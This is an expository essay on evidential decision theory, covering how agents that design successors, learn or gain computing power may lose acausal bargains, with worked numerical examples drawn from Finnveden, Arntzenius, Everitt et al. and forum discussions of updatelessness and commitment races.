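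A successor that made this mistake would conclude that nobody could have influenced its parent, so it would help nobody. Alice would lose by deploying such a successor, because Bob would make the matching choice and deploy one that made the same mistake and never helped her.

Even an imperfect report of Alice's choice can greatly reduce Carol's influence. Suppose Carol thinks there is a 75% chance that Alice will choose *x′* if Carol chooses *x*, and a 25% chance if Carol chooses *y*. The successor then reads a report of Alice's choice that is 90% accurate. If the report says that Alice chose *x′*, these probabilities become about 96% and 75% by Bayes' theorem. If it says she didn't, they become 25% and about 4%. Either way, Carol's influence falls from 0.5 to about 0.21, which is too low to justify paying $1 to send $3.

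Finnveden guesses that, under the no-prediction assumption, the successor can safely use any evidence that isn't causally downstream of its parent's action. This rules out records of what Alice did, as well as the successor's own program, which reflects the choice she made when she built it. The successor can know its own program, but it must set that knowledge aside when it estimates how much influence Carol had.

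The assumption fails for the three agents in a circle. Each began with influence on both neighbours, then lost most of its influence on the one whose choice it saw. Seeing that choice predictably reduced the agent's influence, unlike the evidence from buttons a, b and c.

### Two agents who influence each other

The strange advice about which button to press disappears if there are only two agents in symmetrical situations. In Finnveden's example, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. A button reveals a fact *e* about how much they influence each other. If *e* is true, each has an influence of 0.5 on the other, and paying gains $0.50. If *e* is false, each has an influence of 0.1, and paying loses $0.70.

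Let *p* be the probability that *e* is true, and suppose the button costs a small amount ε. Their options are then worth:

- always pay: 0.50p − 0.70(1 − p)
- press the button and pay only if *e* is true: 0.50p − ε

| Probability that *e* is true | Always pay | Press the button first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$0.58 | $0.05 − ε |
| 50% | −$0.10 | $0.25 − ε |
| 90% | $0.38 | $0.45 − ε |

At 50%, the button turns a deal that neither agent would accept into one that benefits both, so it is worth up to 25 cents. At 90%, the agents would pay each other without it, but it is still worth up to 7 cents because it prevents some bad payments. The button has value only because one answer puts the influence above the one-third threshold and the other puts it below.

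People would normally expect an agent to behave this way, checking whether a correlation is strong enough to act on and then acting accordingly. The circle gave a different answer because Alice's influence on Bob and Carol's influence on Alice were separate facts. In a symmetrical pair, the agent Alice can influence is also the one who can influence her, so a single button determines both influences.

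The result still holds under some disagreement about *p*. Suppose Alice thinks *e* has a 10% chance of being true and Bob thinks it has a 50% chance. Pressing first is worth $0.05 − ε to Alice and $0.25 − ε to Bob, so both will do it if the button costs less than 5 cents. If it costs 15 cents, only Bob gains by pressing it, so Alice would decline. Finnveden thinks it would then be wrong to treat pressing as a matching choice for the two of them.

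Disagreement also creates opportunities to bet. Suppose Alice still pays when *e* is true but Bob now pays when *e* is false, and that these policies match each other. Alice thinks *e* is probably false, so she expects Bob to pay more often than she does. Before the cost of the button, the new deal is worth:

- to Alice: 0.9 × 0.1 × $3 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.17, up from $0.05
- to Bob: 0.5 × 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.25, the same as before

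If Bob pays only 90 cents to send $2.70, both expect to do better than under the original deal, with about 14 cents for Alice and 30 cents for Bob. Bob then pays in exactly the cases where Alice has little influence on him, which is odd for a deal based on influence. Finnveden regards it as an ordinary bet. Agents with different beliefs can bet on anything, and those with bad beliefs tend to lose.

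He suspects that such a bet requires different priors, not just different evidence. By Aumann's agreement theorem, people with the same prior can't keep disagreeing once their current estimates are common knowledge. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, leaves different priors for future work. His players share a prior but can have different beliefs once they know their own values and circumstances. Treutlein finds that, in general, such differences can "put a tax on trade", because agents who think their potential partners are rare expect less in return for helping them. By contrast, Alice and Bob disagree about how strongly they are correlated, which can make a deal look better to both of them.

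### Is there a fact for the successor to find?

Finnveden offers two interpretations of what the buttons might reveal. In the first, Alice knows which kinds of algorithm her choice is correlated with but doesn't know which kind Bob runs, and she learns this from button a. Her uncertainty about Bob is ordinary factual uncertainty, and a successor could reduce it by studying him or reading his code.

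On the second interpretation, Alice already has all the information she will get about both algorithms, but she doesn't know how to turn it into a probability that Bob will pay if she does. Statement *a* is then true if she would conclude, after enough reflection, that her influence on Bob was high. The reflection must stop before it reveals what either of them does, since that would remove the influence. Finnveden expects strange problems with this interpretation, because standard probability theory doesn't cover uncertainty about logic or philosophy.

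A forum writer on acausal trade has raised an objection that applies mainly to the second interpretation. Suppose Alice and Bob have read each other's programs but can't work out what the programs will do. Alice estimates how likely Bob is to cooperate if she cooperates, and how likely he is to cooperate if she defects. Each program has only one actual output. If Alice cooperates, it was mathematically impossible for her program to defect in that situation, so nothing will ever test her estimate of what Bob would have done if she had defected.

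Alice and Bob each learn to make such estimates by using rules of thumb that have worked on mathematical questions whose answers they could check. They could agree on every checkable question and still disagree about what would follow from choices neither makes. The writer therefore calls these correlations subjective, meaning that there is no truth against which all such estimates could be checked.

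This disagreement can prevent cooperation. In one of the writer's examples, Alice considers a commitment that she hopes will lead Bob to cooperate. Using her rules of thumb, she predicts that he would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob, using his own rules of thumb, predicts that he would have cooperated. Because Alice never makes the commitment, neither of them gets any evidence of a mistake, and they can miss the same opportunity every time they meet.

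This objection is less serious for Alice's successor than it first appears, because the successor is trying to find out whether Carol thought, or would have thought on reflection, that she could influence Alice. That can be a fact about Carol even if nothing outside her makes her opinion correct. The successor could work out Carol's opinion by learning how she forms such opinions and applying her methods instead of its own.

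It does need the others to do the same. The best policy in the button case was worth $0.90 because Bob judged *a* true exactly when Alice would have. Suppose instead that Bob's successor judges *a* by its own methods, still finds it true half the time, and agrees with Alice's considered view with probability *r*. Her policy is then worth $1.50 × *r* − $0.60. When *r* is below about 73%, she would do better to ignore the buttons and always pay Carol. When *r* is 50%, the successor's verdict is no better than a coin toss, and the policy is worth $0.15, the same as when she relied on button a.

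The forum writer considers whether Alice could solve the problem by reasoning about how Bob thinks. Bob's program is as complex as hers, so this may take too much computation. She would also have to predict how Bob would respond to something she may not do, and their methods can differ on that question too. Talking may not help either. If Alice's program outputs a promise to cooperate on some condition, Bob still has to infer from that output how she would behave if he met the condition.

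The writer's preferred remedy is to compare methods by their results. Suppose two agents are deciding jointly whether to do something, and disagree about how strongly their decision would be correlated with a third agent's choice. They can test their rules of thumb on other mathematical questions and rely more on the ones that predict the answers best. In the fullest version, they combine everything in a single *logical inductor*, a formal model of a reasoner that estimates the probabilities of mathematical statements by letting many simple traders bet on them. The combined inductor would contain both agents' traders and be given every answer that either agent had seen.

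This procedure can't directly show that an estimate of a correlation is correct. It relies on the hope that methods with a good record on checkable questions will also do well on uncheckable ones. It also uses a lot of resources, and an inductor that learns enough to judge the correlation well might also learn what the third agent does, which would destroy the influence it was meant to measure. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alice would estimate what Bob will do given her choice, while Bob would estimate what she will do given his. The writer thinks they could still share their rules of thumb, even though they are estimating different things.

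On Finnveden's first interpretation, there is a fact about which program Bob runs, and the successor can learn it. This only partly answers the objection, because the successor must still judge how strongly that program's output is correlated with Alice's. The objection is strongest for agents with very different programs and weakest for near-copies, since the writer accepts that experience strongly supports the belief that a near-copy will do the same thing. Even for very different programs, the writer is mildly optimistic that highly intelligent agents will settle on similar methods, and gives a 20% chance that superintelligent AI systems trying to coordinate would fail because of this problem.

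## An agent that learns without rewriting itself

An EDT agent that never modifies its own code still has a successor, because tomorrow it will know more. For example, Alice on Monday (Alice-1) has Alice on Tuesday (Alice-2) as her successor. They share values, a prior and a decision rule, but Alice-2 has more evidence. Alice-1 can't dictate what Alice-2 does, but she can influence it by choosing what Alice-2 will know.

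### How learning changes whom Alice helps

Suppose Alice learns on Monday night whether some fact is true. Finnveden points out that three things have changed by Tuesday: she knows the fact, she knows what she chose on Monday, and her evidence about other agents now comes from Tuesday's choice. A parent can program its successor to use the fact but still go by Monday's correlations. An ordinary EDT agent has to accept all three changes together.

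Learning can therefore end a correlation. If Alice sees what Bob did, her own choice gives her no further evidence about his. If she studies an argument that Bob has never met, they may stop reasoning alike. The same argument may make her reason more like Carol, who already knows it.

Suppose the argument is in a free book that Alice can read on Monday night. Reading it would have the same effect as building the machine in the earlier example with payments of $1 for $3. Alice-2 would be correlated with Carol instead of Bob, and would pay Carol. Suppose also that Alice-1's decision about the book has an influence of 0.6 on whether Bob remains able to pay her and does so, but no influence on Carol. As before, Alice-1 expects to gain 80 cents if her successor pays Bob and to lose $1 if it pays Carol, so she would pay up to $1.80 to avoid reading the book. After reading it, Alice-2 would disagree,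 because she would expect to gain 80 cents by paying Carol.

### Reasons to avoid information

In Finnveden's definition, Alice avoids information if she strictly prefers one action to another when the only difference in their consequences is that her later self knows less. He leaves aside reasons that any decision theory would accept, such as not wanting to hear the end of a film. He finds three that are peculiar to EDT:

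- Alice's later self, or a correlated agent with the same values, would use the information in a way that serves those values less well.
- Correlated agents with different values would make the matching decision to learn, and would then do less for Alice.
- Other agents would observe that agents like Alice gather information in such situations, and would respond in a way that is worse for her.

He knows of only one plausible story for the first reason, the one in which Alice-2 acquires new correlations and spends money on Carol. His no-prediction assumption rules out the third reason.

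The second reason needs more explanation. Alice's decision to stay ignorant is evidence that Bob stays ignorant only if Bob has a similar reason to. His reason must be that he hopes to influence Alice, or someone else who hopes to influence a further agent, and so on. Finnveden thinks this chain must eventually lead back to Alice's decision, much as in the circle of three agents. Otherwise her situation would be too different from the other agents' for her to influence them on purpose.

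Alice's learning could harm correlated agents by ending the correlation that made her help them, as with Bob and the book. She could also learn too much about her own bargaining position, or become more capable when her values partly conflict with theirs. Finnveden doesn't think greater capability is a problem by itself, because an Alice-2 who still wanted to keep Alice-1's deals would do no more harm than Alice-1 would have accepted. It becomes a problem if Alice-2 wants to escape a deal and learns how.

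He concludes that, under the no-prediction assumption, learning doesn't harm an EDT agent if its correlations stay the same and it doesn't learn too much about its bargaining position.

### Learning who has the power

Finnveden illustrates the danger of learning about one's bargaining position with two agents who each have a 50% chance of gaining power. He gives no payoffs, but it is easy to add some. Suppose exactly one of Alice and Bob will have power, and that agent can pay $1 to give the other $3. Their choices are perfectly correlated. Before they know who has power, a policy of paying is worth to each of them:

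0.5 × (−$1) + 0.5 × $3 = $1

Now suppose both learn that Alice has the power. Bob has nothing to pay with, so her payment can't be evidence that he will pay her. Paying would only cost her $1, so she keeps the money. Bob would have done the same in her place. If the news arrives before either has committed, they lose the bargain, and each gives up an expected gain of $1.

They could save it by acting early. For example, each might be able to sign a payment order on Monday that a bank will carry out only if the signer turns out to have power. Each can also look up who has power before deciding whether to sign. If Alice looks, Bob looks too, and whichever has power doesn't sign. If she doesn't look, both sign, so not looking is worth $1 to her.

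Her ignorance helps her only as evidence about Bob's. If her decision whether to look were no evidence about Bob's, she would look, refuse to sign if she had power, and save an expected 50 cents. If her decision has an influence of *d* on whether Bob stays ignorant and signs, not looking is better by $1.50 × *d* − $0.50, so she stays ignorant when *d* is above a third.

A hint about who has power needn't prevent the bargain. Suppose both see a forecast that Alice has power with probability *q*. If their choices remain perfectly correlated even though their prospects differ, her expected gain from signing is $3 × (1 − *q*) − $1 × *q*, or $3 − $4*q*. She still gains 20 cents by signing if *q* is 70%, but she would lose 20 cents if it is 80%, so she would then refuse.

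Finnveden suggests that a group might do best to commit to its current estimates of everyone's bargaining power before investigating what each person wants, but he hasn't shown this. He expects that an EDT agent could fairly easily design a successor that avoids the problem, but he doesn't know a neat algorithm for it.

### When Alice-1 wants the evidence

Alice-1 can also have reason to seek evidence about correlations, but she must consider whether Alice-2 will act on it. Alice-1 wants to help agents who think they can influence Alice-1, while Alice-2 will help those who think they can influence Alice-2. Finnveden argues that evidence is generally useful to Alice-1 only if it bears on both groups.

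The symmetrical case gives a numerical example. Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a button reveals a fact about their influence on each other. The fact is equally likely to be true or false. For each of Alice's two selves, the influence is either 0.5 if the fact is true and 0.1 if it is false, as before, or 0.3 whether or not it is true. Without the button, Alice-2 doesn't pay, because an average influence of 0.3 is too low.

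| Whose influence depends on the fact | What Alice-2 does after pressing | Value of pressing to Alice-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both selves' | pays if the fact is true | +$0.25 |
| Only Alice-1's | never pays | $0 |
| Only Alice-2's | pays if the fact is true | −$0.05 |

In the second row, Alice-1 would like to use the answer but can't get Alice-2 to act on it. In the third, the answer leads Alice-2 to make payments half the time, and Alice-1 estimates that each payment loses 10 cents, so she would pay up to 5 cents to keep the button out of her own reach.

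If Alice-1 and Alice-2 are correlated with different agents who have the same values, a button that informs both of them can still be worth pressing, because each wants to promote those values.

### Two ways for an EDT agent to plan ahead

These calculations count only Alice-1's present choice as evidence. She predicts what Alice-2 will do, but she doesn't treat it as further evidence about Bob or Carol. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) shows that EDT doesn't settle whether she should.

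They consider an agent that alternates between acting and observing, in a world with a hidden state that may influence both its actions and what it sees. When the agent predicts its next observation, there are two natural quantities it could use:

- the *action-evidential* version uses P(observation | history, next action)
- the *policy-evidential* version uses P(observation | history, next action and the rest of the agent's policy)

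Everitt and colleagues describe the first version of EDT as updating on "what I do next" and the second as updating on "the kind of agent I am". In both, the agent considers only plans it would carry out when the time came. CDT has only one version because a CDT agent doesn't treat its own actions as evidence.

Both kinds of EDT agent avoid information in a version of Newcomb's problem where they may look into the closed box before choosing. After looking, either agent would take both boxes. If the predictor errs 1% of the time and the odds are even that the closed box is full, both agents value staying ignorant and taking one box at $990,000. The action-evidential agent values looking at $501,000, because the act of looking is not evidence about the contents. The policy-evidential agent also counts its later choice of both boxes as evidence that the closed box is empty, so it values looking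 at only $11,000 and would pay about twice as much as the action-evidential agent to stay ignorant.

The two versions recommend different actions in a problem about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected. Seeing a doctor guarantees a cure but reduces the agent's utility by 4 units, while an untreated infection reduces it by 10. A healthy agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten, and an infected one that skips the doctor meets a kitten 20% of the time. Petting the kitten adds 1 unit of utility, but infected agents pet it 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%. Both kinds of EDT agent would refuse to pet it, since petting would be evidence of infection.

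The action-evidential agent gets no evidence that it is healthy until it has met the kitten and left it alone. It scores skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays for the cure. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet any kitten as evidence from the start that it is healthy. Everitt and colleagues calculate that it scores skipping the doctor at about −3.5, so it stays at home.

That second figure depends on a detail of the paper's model. An infected agent that meets no kitten still makes a choice with no consequences, and the model gives it only a 50% chance of choosing in line with the policy. This halves the weight of the histories in which the agent is ill and sees no kitten. Without that choice, the same formula gives about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent also goes to the doctor. The verbal explanation is closer to a different calculation, in which the agent conditions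 on being disposed to leave a kitten alone whether or not it meets one. Its chance of infection is then 20%, and skipping the doctor scores −2. The distinction between the two versions is real, but the example supports the verdict less firmly than the original figures suggest.

An action-evidential Alice-1 objects to reading the book because her decision to read it is no evidence that Carol will pay her. A policy-evidential Alice-1 would also count Alice-2's later payment to Carol as evidence that Carol pays, so she might have much less reason to object. Finnveden's claim that Alice-1 doesn't care about Alice-2's new correlations therefore seems to assume either an action-evidential Alice-1 or one who knows herself so well that she would learn nothing new from her later payment.

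### The older complaint

In the decision theory that Leonard Savage developed in 1954, free information can't lower an agent's expected utility, because at worst the agent ignores it and chooses as it would have anyway. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, notes that this result assumes that an agent's acts, including its act of learning, are no evidence about the state of the world. EDT is designed for cases where acts are such evidence. Critics have therefore argued since at least 1980 that EDT agents can expect to lose by learning. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz lists Adams and Rosenkrantz, Skyrms and Arntzenius among them.

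Arntzenius (2007) makes the complaint in *No Regrets* with a small version of Newcomb's problem. Box A holds $10 if a predictor expected Mary to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Box B holds $1. Mary thinks the predictor is 90% reliable, so under EDT taking A alone is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. She types her choice into a computer. Before anyone acts on it, she sees what is in the boxes, and by then she is no longer certain what she typed. Taking both is now worth $1 more than taking A alone, whether A is empty ($1 against $0) or full ($11 against $10). So while typing "A", Mary could foresee that she would soon wish she had typed "both".

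Arntzenius holds that merely learning something shouldn't produce a foreseeable change of this kind. If Mary thinks A is equally likely to be full or empty, her later scores average $5 for A alone and $6 for both. Her present scores are $9 and $2 because EDT weights the possible contents differently for each choice. The later averages would match her present scores if what she will see were independent of what she chooses. Finnveden's proof that evidence preserves expected influence gets this independence from its no-prediction assumption.

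He supports this with an argument about advice. Suppose a friend shares your values and initial beliefs, knows something you don't, and may tell you only what to do. Surely you should follow the friend's advice, and a better-informed later self is such a friend. Schwarz agrees that defenders of EDT need to explain what is wrong with the closely related principle that you should prefer an option if you would prefer it given every possible answer to some question.

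Learning can also make EDT agents poorer on average. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* recounts a case from Arntzenius in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. An uninformed agent bets on the Yankees and expects to gain 70 cents. Suppose instead that, before an EDT agent bets, an infallible forecaster tells it whether it will win its bet. If told it will win, the agent bets on the Red Sox because it would rather win $2 than $1. If told it will lose, it also bets on the Red Sox because it would rather lose $1 than $2. It therefore loses 70 cents on average. Before hearing the forecast, the agent would pay up to $1.40 to avoid hearing it.

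An agent that pays to stay ignorant here is protecting itself from a later choice that it already considers bad. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a case where paying offers no such protection. John's captors toss a coin and will torture him if it lands tails. A light then flashes red with 90% probability after tails and 10% after heads, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is red. His captors erase his memory after the first round and run a second. He sees red, doesn't know which round it is, and is certain that he always makes the same choice after seeing red.

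If John doesn't pay, he is 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, he must have seen either red twice, which leaves the chance at 90%, or green and then red, which puts it at 50%. His confidence then falls between the two, so an EDT agent in his position pays. The payment affects neither the coin nor any later decision. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this a much stronger objection than the cases in which an agent avoids information to stop its later self from choosing badly. They acknowledge that their calculation depends on a disputed view of how someone who doesn't know the time should treat what he sees.

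CDT agents can also refuse free information. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz gives an example from Maher in which a psychologist has put one coin in a black box and another in a white box. You may look in the white box and then bet that the coin in the black box shows heads, winning 50 cents if you are right and losing $1 if you are wrong. If the psychologist predicted that you would look, he placed the black box's coin heads up. Suppose he is 90% reliable and you start out 50% confident of heads. A CDT agent that has looked is 90% confident of heads, so it bets and expects to gain 35 cents. Before looking, it holds its confidence fixed at 50%, so it expects that bet to lose 25 cents and would pay to avoid looking. An EDT agent looks, because looking is evidence that the black box's coin shows heads.

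### Keeping Monday's bargain

Suppose Alice and Bob meant to honour the power-sharing bargain but neither signed anything. Alice wakes on Tuesday with the power, and both know it. Under EDT, she should keep the dollar unless paying it is evidence of something else she wants.

If Alice will face similar bargains later, paying today may be evidence that she and her future partners will pay then too. Each bargain that both sides keep is worth $1 to her beforehand. If paying now raises the chance that both sides keep each future bargain by 0.3, four such bargains are enough to justify paying. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower in a similar way, arguing that someone who gives in today has less reason to expect to hold out tomorrow. But this reason to pay disappears if Alice will never face such a bargain again.

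*Disentangling four motivations* sets out four ways someone who doesn't already follow an updateless theory might come to act like an updateless agent. One is to have become son-of-EDT beforehand, but Alice had the chance to do that on Monday and didn't take it.

Alice may instead care about what happens in the world where Bob got the power. Since their choices are perfectly correlated, her payment is evidence that Bob pays her in that world. If she values a dollar there at a fraction *w* of a dollar here, paying is worth $3*w* − $1, so she should pay when *w* is above a third. This reason to pay applies to an EDT agent that never had a chance to commit, if it is confident enough that the other world exists. It doesn't apply if a digit of π determined who got the power, because no possible world has a different digit. The post treats preferences about impossible worlds as nonsensical.

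A third motivation is an agent's uncertainty about where it is. In counterfactual mugging, when Omega asks an agent for money, the agent might suspect that it is a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction. In that case, paying helps the real agent. Even a CDT agent could accept this reasoning. However, a simulation that uses little compute might behave differently from the complex agent it simulates, and Omega could simulate an agent with other values, which would have no interest in helping the real one. The idea also helps Alice very little, since nobody in her bargain needs to simulate her.

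Finally, Alice could reject the alternatives and adopt an updateless theory directly. The post's main argument for this is that updating agents have trouble with anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to infer from one's own existence and position, and can accept sets of bets that are certain to lose overall. A commenter replied that nobody can avoid anthropic questions, because every agent needs some view of how likely it was to exist and observe what it does. Anyone who adopts an updateless theory must also choose a prior, which determines which past bargains are worth keeping.

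Another commenter treats the problem as trade between versions of an agent. Alice with the power may see no reason to trade with a version of herself who lacks it and doesn't exist. But she may take account of Monday's Alice, who didn't know which of them would exist and cared about both. This explains how the absent Alice's interests could affect her decision, though it still assumes that she has reason to trade with Monday's Alice.

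Some people supply that reason by treating the payment as cooperation with one's past self. They grant that keeping the dollar may maximise Alice's expected utility on Tuesday, as standard decision theory implies, but think she should still be loyal to the plan she would have wanted to bind herself to. People do keep resolutions this way, for instance when they get up early because they decided to the night before.

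The opposing view is that an earlier plan gives Alice no reason to follow it. Alice-2 knows everything Alice-1 knew, and also knows that she has the power. Alice-1's expected gain of $1 was the average of losing $1 and gaining $3, and only the loss is now possible. *Disentangling four motivations* acknowledges that the updateless action is, to a first approximation, bad by one's current lights. Arntzenius's argument about the friend also supports this view, since a friend who knew who had the power would tell Alice to keep her dollar.

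Loyalty to an earlier plan becomes harder to defend as the stakes rise. In a case devised by the philosopher William MacAskill, an agent must take one of two boxes. It sees a live bomb in one and can take the other for a small fee. An almost infallible predictor put the bomb there only because it expected the agent to take the other box. Beforehand, the agent would have committed to taking the box that now holds the bomb, since the predictor would then almost certainly have left that box empty and the agent would have saved the fee. If the agent sticks to that plan after seeing the bomb, it will burn to death.

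An EDT agent can still be loyal to its earlier self, within limits. If Alice values loyalty to her Monday self at more than $1, she will pay Bob under EDT, and she will still avoid the bomb unless she values loyalty more than her life. But this loyalty is a value that wasn't in the original payoffs. If she cares only about the money in her own world and will never face such a bargain again, she has no reason to pay on Tuesday, so Monday was her last chance to secure the deal.

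## An agent that rewrites itself as it gains computing power

Alice can lose a good bargain without observing anything new, because calculating also changes what she knows. Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with her but uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks her for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts she would have paid had the digit been even. On Monday, Alice doesn't have the computing power to find the digit, so she gives even and odd a 50% chance each. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 to her, as with the coin. On Tuesday, she will have a much faster computer. If she is still an ordinary EDT agent and finds that the digit is even, she will refuse to pay.

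An updateless agent avoids this problem with a coin flip by leaving the result out of its calculation. This is harder with a digit of π, because the agent might compute the digit itself while working out which policy is best.

### Choosing a program for a faster computer

A short forum post suggests limiting how much computation goes into choosing the policy. Monday's Alice, with her slow computer, chooses the program that Tuesday's Alice will run on the fast one. Whatever Monday's Alice can work out within her limit counts as known. The program can still compute harder facts, but those facts don't affect which program she chooses.

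A policy is normally a table that pairs each possible observation with an action. Here the observations are the results of long calculations, so a single program can do the calculations and then look up the action. Conversely, any program that outputs an action defines such a table. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a program.

For Omega's game, Monday's Alice chooses a program that pays whatever the digit is. Tuesday's Alice can still compute the digit and use it for other decisions. If someone also offers her an even bet of $100 on whether the digit is odd, the best program computes the digit and wins $100 for certain, while betting without computing it has an expected value of zero.

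According to the post, any agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself becomes updateless. Tuesday's Alice follows the policy that Monday's Alice chose before the hard calculations were possible, so she is the updateless version of Monday's Alice. She is also the agent that Monday's Alice turned herself into. The construction works with any rule X for choosing the program, so "son-of-X" and "updateless X" would name the same agent.

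The writer had found "son-of-X" unsatisfying because it describes an agent only indirectly. One reader replied that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its choice of successor, and if we don't, we already have a problem. This is a fair point about whether to build an X agent, but it doesn't show that the successor is better than its parent. In Retro Blackmail, for example, a CDT agent would choose a successor that still pays the researcher who holds the parent's original code.

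### Is son-of-EDT the same as updateless EDT?

Finnveden says that son-of-EDT is not updateless EDT in the most natural sense of the term, which seems to contradict the forum post. By updateless EDT he means a rule that uses the parent's prior to score the successor's possible actions. An EDT parent choosing a successor uses the same prior, but scores her own choice. With the ordinary EDT successor included, there are three rules:

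| Rule | Whose beliefs it uses | What it treats as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EDT successor | the successor's, after learning | the successor's action |
| Updateless EDT, as Finnveden uses the term | the parent's prior | the successor's action |
| Son-of-EDT | the parent's prior | the parent's choice of successor |

The two claims are compatible under these definitions, although neither writer makes the comparison. In the forum construction, the small agent chooses a program by its own rule. If that rule is EDT, it judges each program by how well things will go given that it chooses that program, as Finnveden's parent does. The two writers therefore agree about what an EDT parent would build but use "updateless EDT" to mean different things.

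Omega's game can't distinguish the two uses, because Omega predicts whether Tuesday's Alice will pay. Her choice on Monday of a program that pays and her payment on Tuesday are equally good evidence about that prediction, so paying scores $4,950 either way.

A bargain with Bob can separate them. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to send Bob $3 if the digit is even, and he can do the same for her if it is odd. Let *d* be the influence of Monday's Alice on whether Bob chooses a program that pays. For her, a program that pays when the digit is even is worth:

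0.5 × $3 × d − 0.5 × $1 = $1.50d − $0.50

If *d* is 0.6, she gains 40 cents by choosing that program. But if her successor, which runs very different code, has no influence on Bob's successor, and it is updateless but uses its own correlations, it would set *d* to 0, value paying at −50 cents and keep the dollar. If the two influences were reversed, the successor would want to pay and Monday's Alice would want to stop it, as in Finnveden's case of the defector.

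The two rules can differ only if the successor makes a decision of its own. If Monday's Alice fixes every response in advance and the program only looks them up, her choice is the only one to evaluate, so the rules agree.

Extra computing power also complicates Finnveden's guess that the successor can safely use any evidence that isn't causally downstream of its parent's action. Tuesday's Alice could run the old code of Monday's Alice to see what it chooses. Her choice on Monday doesn't cause the code's output, but the output reveals that choice as surely as a written record would, so the successor would have to ignore it too. Finnveden's no-prediction assumption excludes this calculation because its result is correlated with her choice. However, the successor would still need some way other than causal order to recognise such calculations.

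### How long should the small agent think?

The forum construction also doesn't specify how much computing power to give the small agent. A commenter who had proposed something similar in 2011 pointed out that with too little, the agent's estimates are so noisy that it may choose a terrible program. With too much, it learns facts that make it lose acausal bargains.

*Two Types of Updatelessness*, another forum post, led to a discussion that illustrates the problem with a game about whether some large number is prime. One participant asked how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should apply before choosing its policy. It is easy to add numbers. Suppose Omega picks a hundred-digit number at random. If the number is prime, Omega gives Alice $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid otherwise. If the number isn't prime, it asks her for $100. About one in 230 numbers of this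 size is prime, and each simple check that the number passes raises the chance. Suppose this one passes the first few but is not in fact prime:

| What Alice has checked | Chance that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| only its size | 0.43% | −$56 |
| that it is odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| that it is odd and not divisible by 3 | 1.3% | +$32 |
| a full test | 0% | −$100 |

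Alice would refuse after the first or second row, pay after the third and refuse again after a full test. None of these is an obvious place to stop.

The plan for the construction was to leave the amount of thinking as an adjustable setting, in the hope of proving that an agent does well on sufficiently remote problems if the setting is high enough. The writer conceded that this wouldn't solve the problem, but thought it might show what a solution would achieve.

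If several people are building AI systems, each also has an incentive to choose the setting too low. A system that thinks less can commit sooner, so the others may have to adapt to its commitment, and it avoids learning what they have committed to. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) discusses this race among agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. When many others can observe an agent's thoughts and act on them, the agent cannot bluff, and Kokotajlo describes a constant pressure to commit before thinking any longer.

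Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explains the pressure with the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down but a collision is the worst result for both. An agent can avoid collisions by waiting to see what the other does and backing down if necessary, but an opponent who knows this can hold firm and win.

Suppose two agents that both wait get $2 each. An agent that commits to holding firm gets $3 against one that waits, which gets $1. If both commit, each loses $10. If Alice thinks Bob will commit with probability *q*, her options are worth:

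- commit: $3 × (1 − q) − $10 × q = $3 − $13q
- wait: $2 × (1 − q) + $1 × q = $2 − q

Committing is better when *q* is below one in twelve. If each thinks the other has a 5% chance of committing, both value committing at $2.35 and waiting at $1.95, so both commit and lose $10 each.

This calculation assumes that Alice's decision is no evidence about Bob's. Suppose she thinks he has a 5% chance of committing if she waits and a higher chance if she commits. If that higher chance exceeds about 8%, an EDT agent waits. An influence of just over 0.03 is therefore enough to make her wait, because a collision would be so bad. But the influence must be on whether Bob commits early. Being correlated with him in later dilemmas doesn't have this effect.

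Alice already knows some things, however early she rewrites herself. Omega might say that it would have given her $10,000 if the first digit of π had been 4, and ask for $100 because it is 3. Monday's Alice already knows the digit is 3, so she has no reason to choose a program that pays. Another commenter objected to the construction because the successor ignores every possibility the agent had already ruled out when it rewrote itself. The commenter would prefer all versions of an agent to share a fixed definition of their values, broad enough to cover such possibilities. The versions could then have different decision procedures and cooperate as unrelated agents do. The commenter was "utterly confused" about how to define values this way, and someone else asked how we know that unrelated agents can cooperate so widely.

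An EDT parent wouldn't see it as a fault that the successor neglects these possibilities, because the parent doesn't value them either when it chooses. The objection is therefore persuasive only to someone who already thinks Alice should care about a world in which π begins with 4.

### When an agent approves of a successor like itself

An agent that keeps gaining computing power may rewrite itself many times, so it matters whether each version would keep the same decision rule. In their work on tiling, Demski and colleagues ask whether an agent's earlier moments trust its later ones, where each moment makes one decision. An earlier moment *trusts* a later one if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify the later one.

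The theorems concern two versions of updateless decision theory. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, while UDT 1.0 chooses only the action for the current observation. Like EDT, both score an option by its expected utility given that the agent takes it, but they calculate that expectation from the prior.

A game with two buttons shows the difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. An agent chooses red or green, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is its second turn. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses green both times. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent thinks its other choice will be red with probability *r*, whatever it does now. Red is then worth $5*r* and green is worth $10 × (1 − *r*), so it chooses red when *r* is above two thirds. It can end up with $5 even though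 it would prefer the policy that pays $10.

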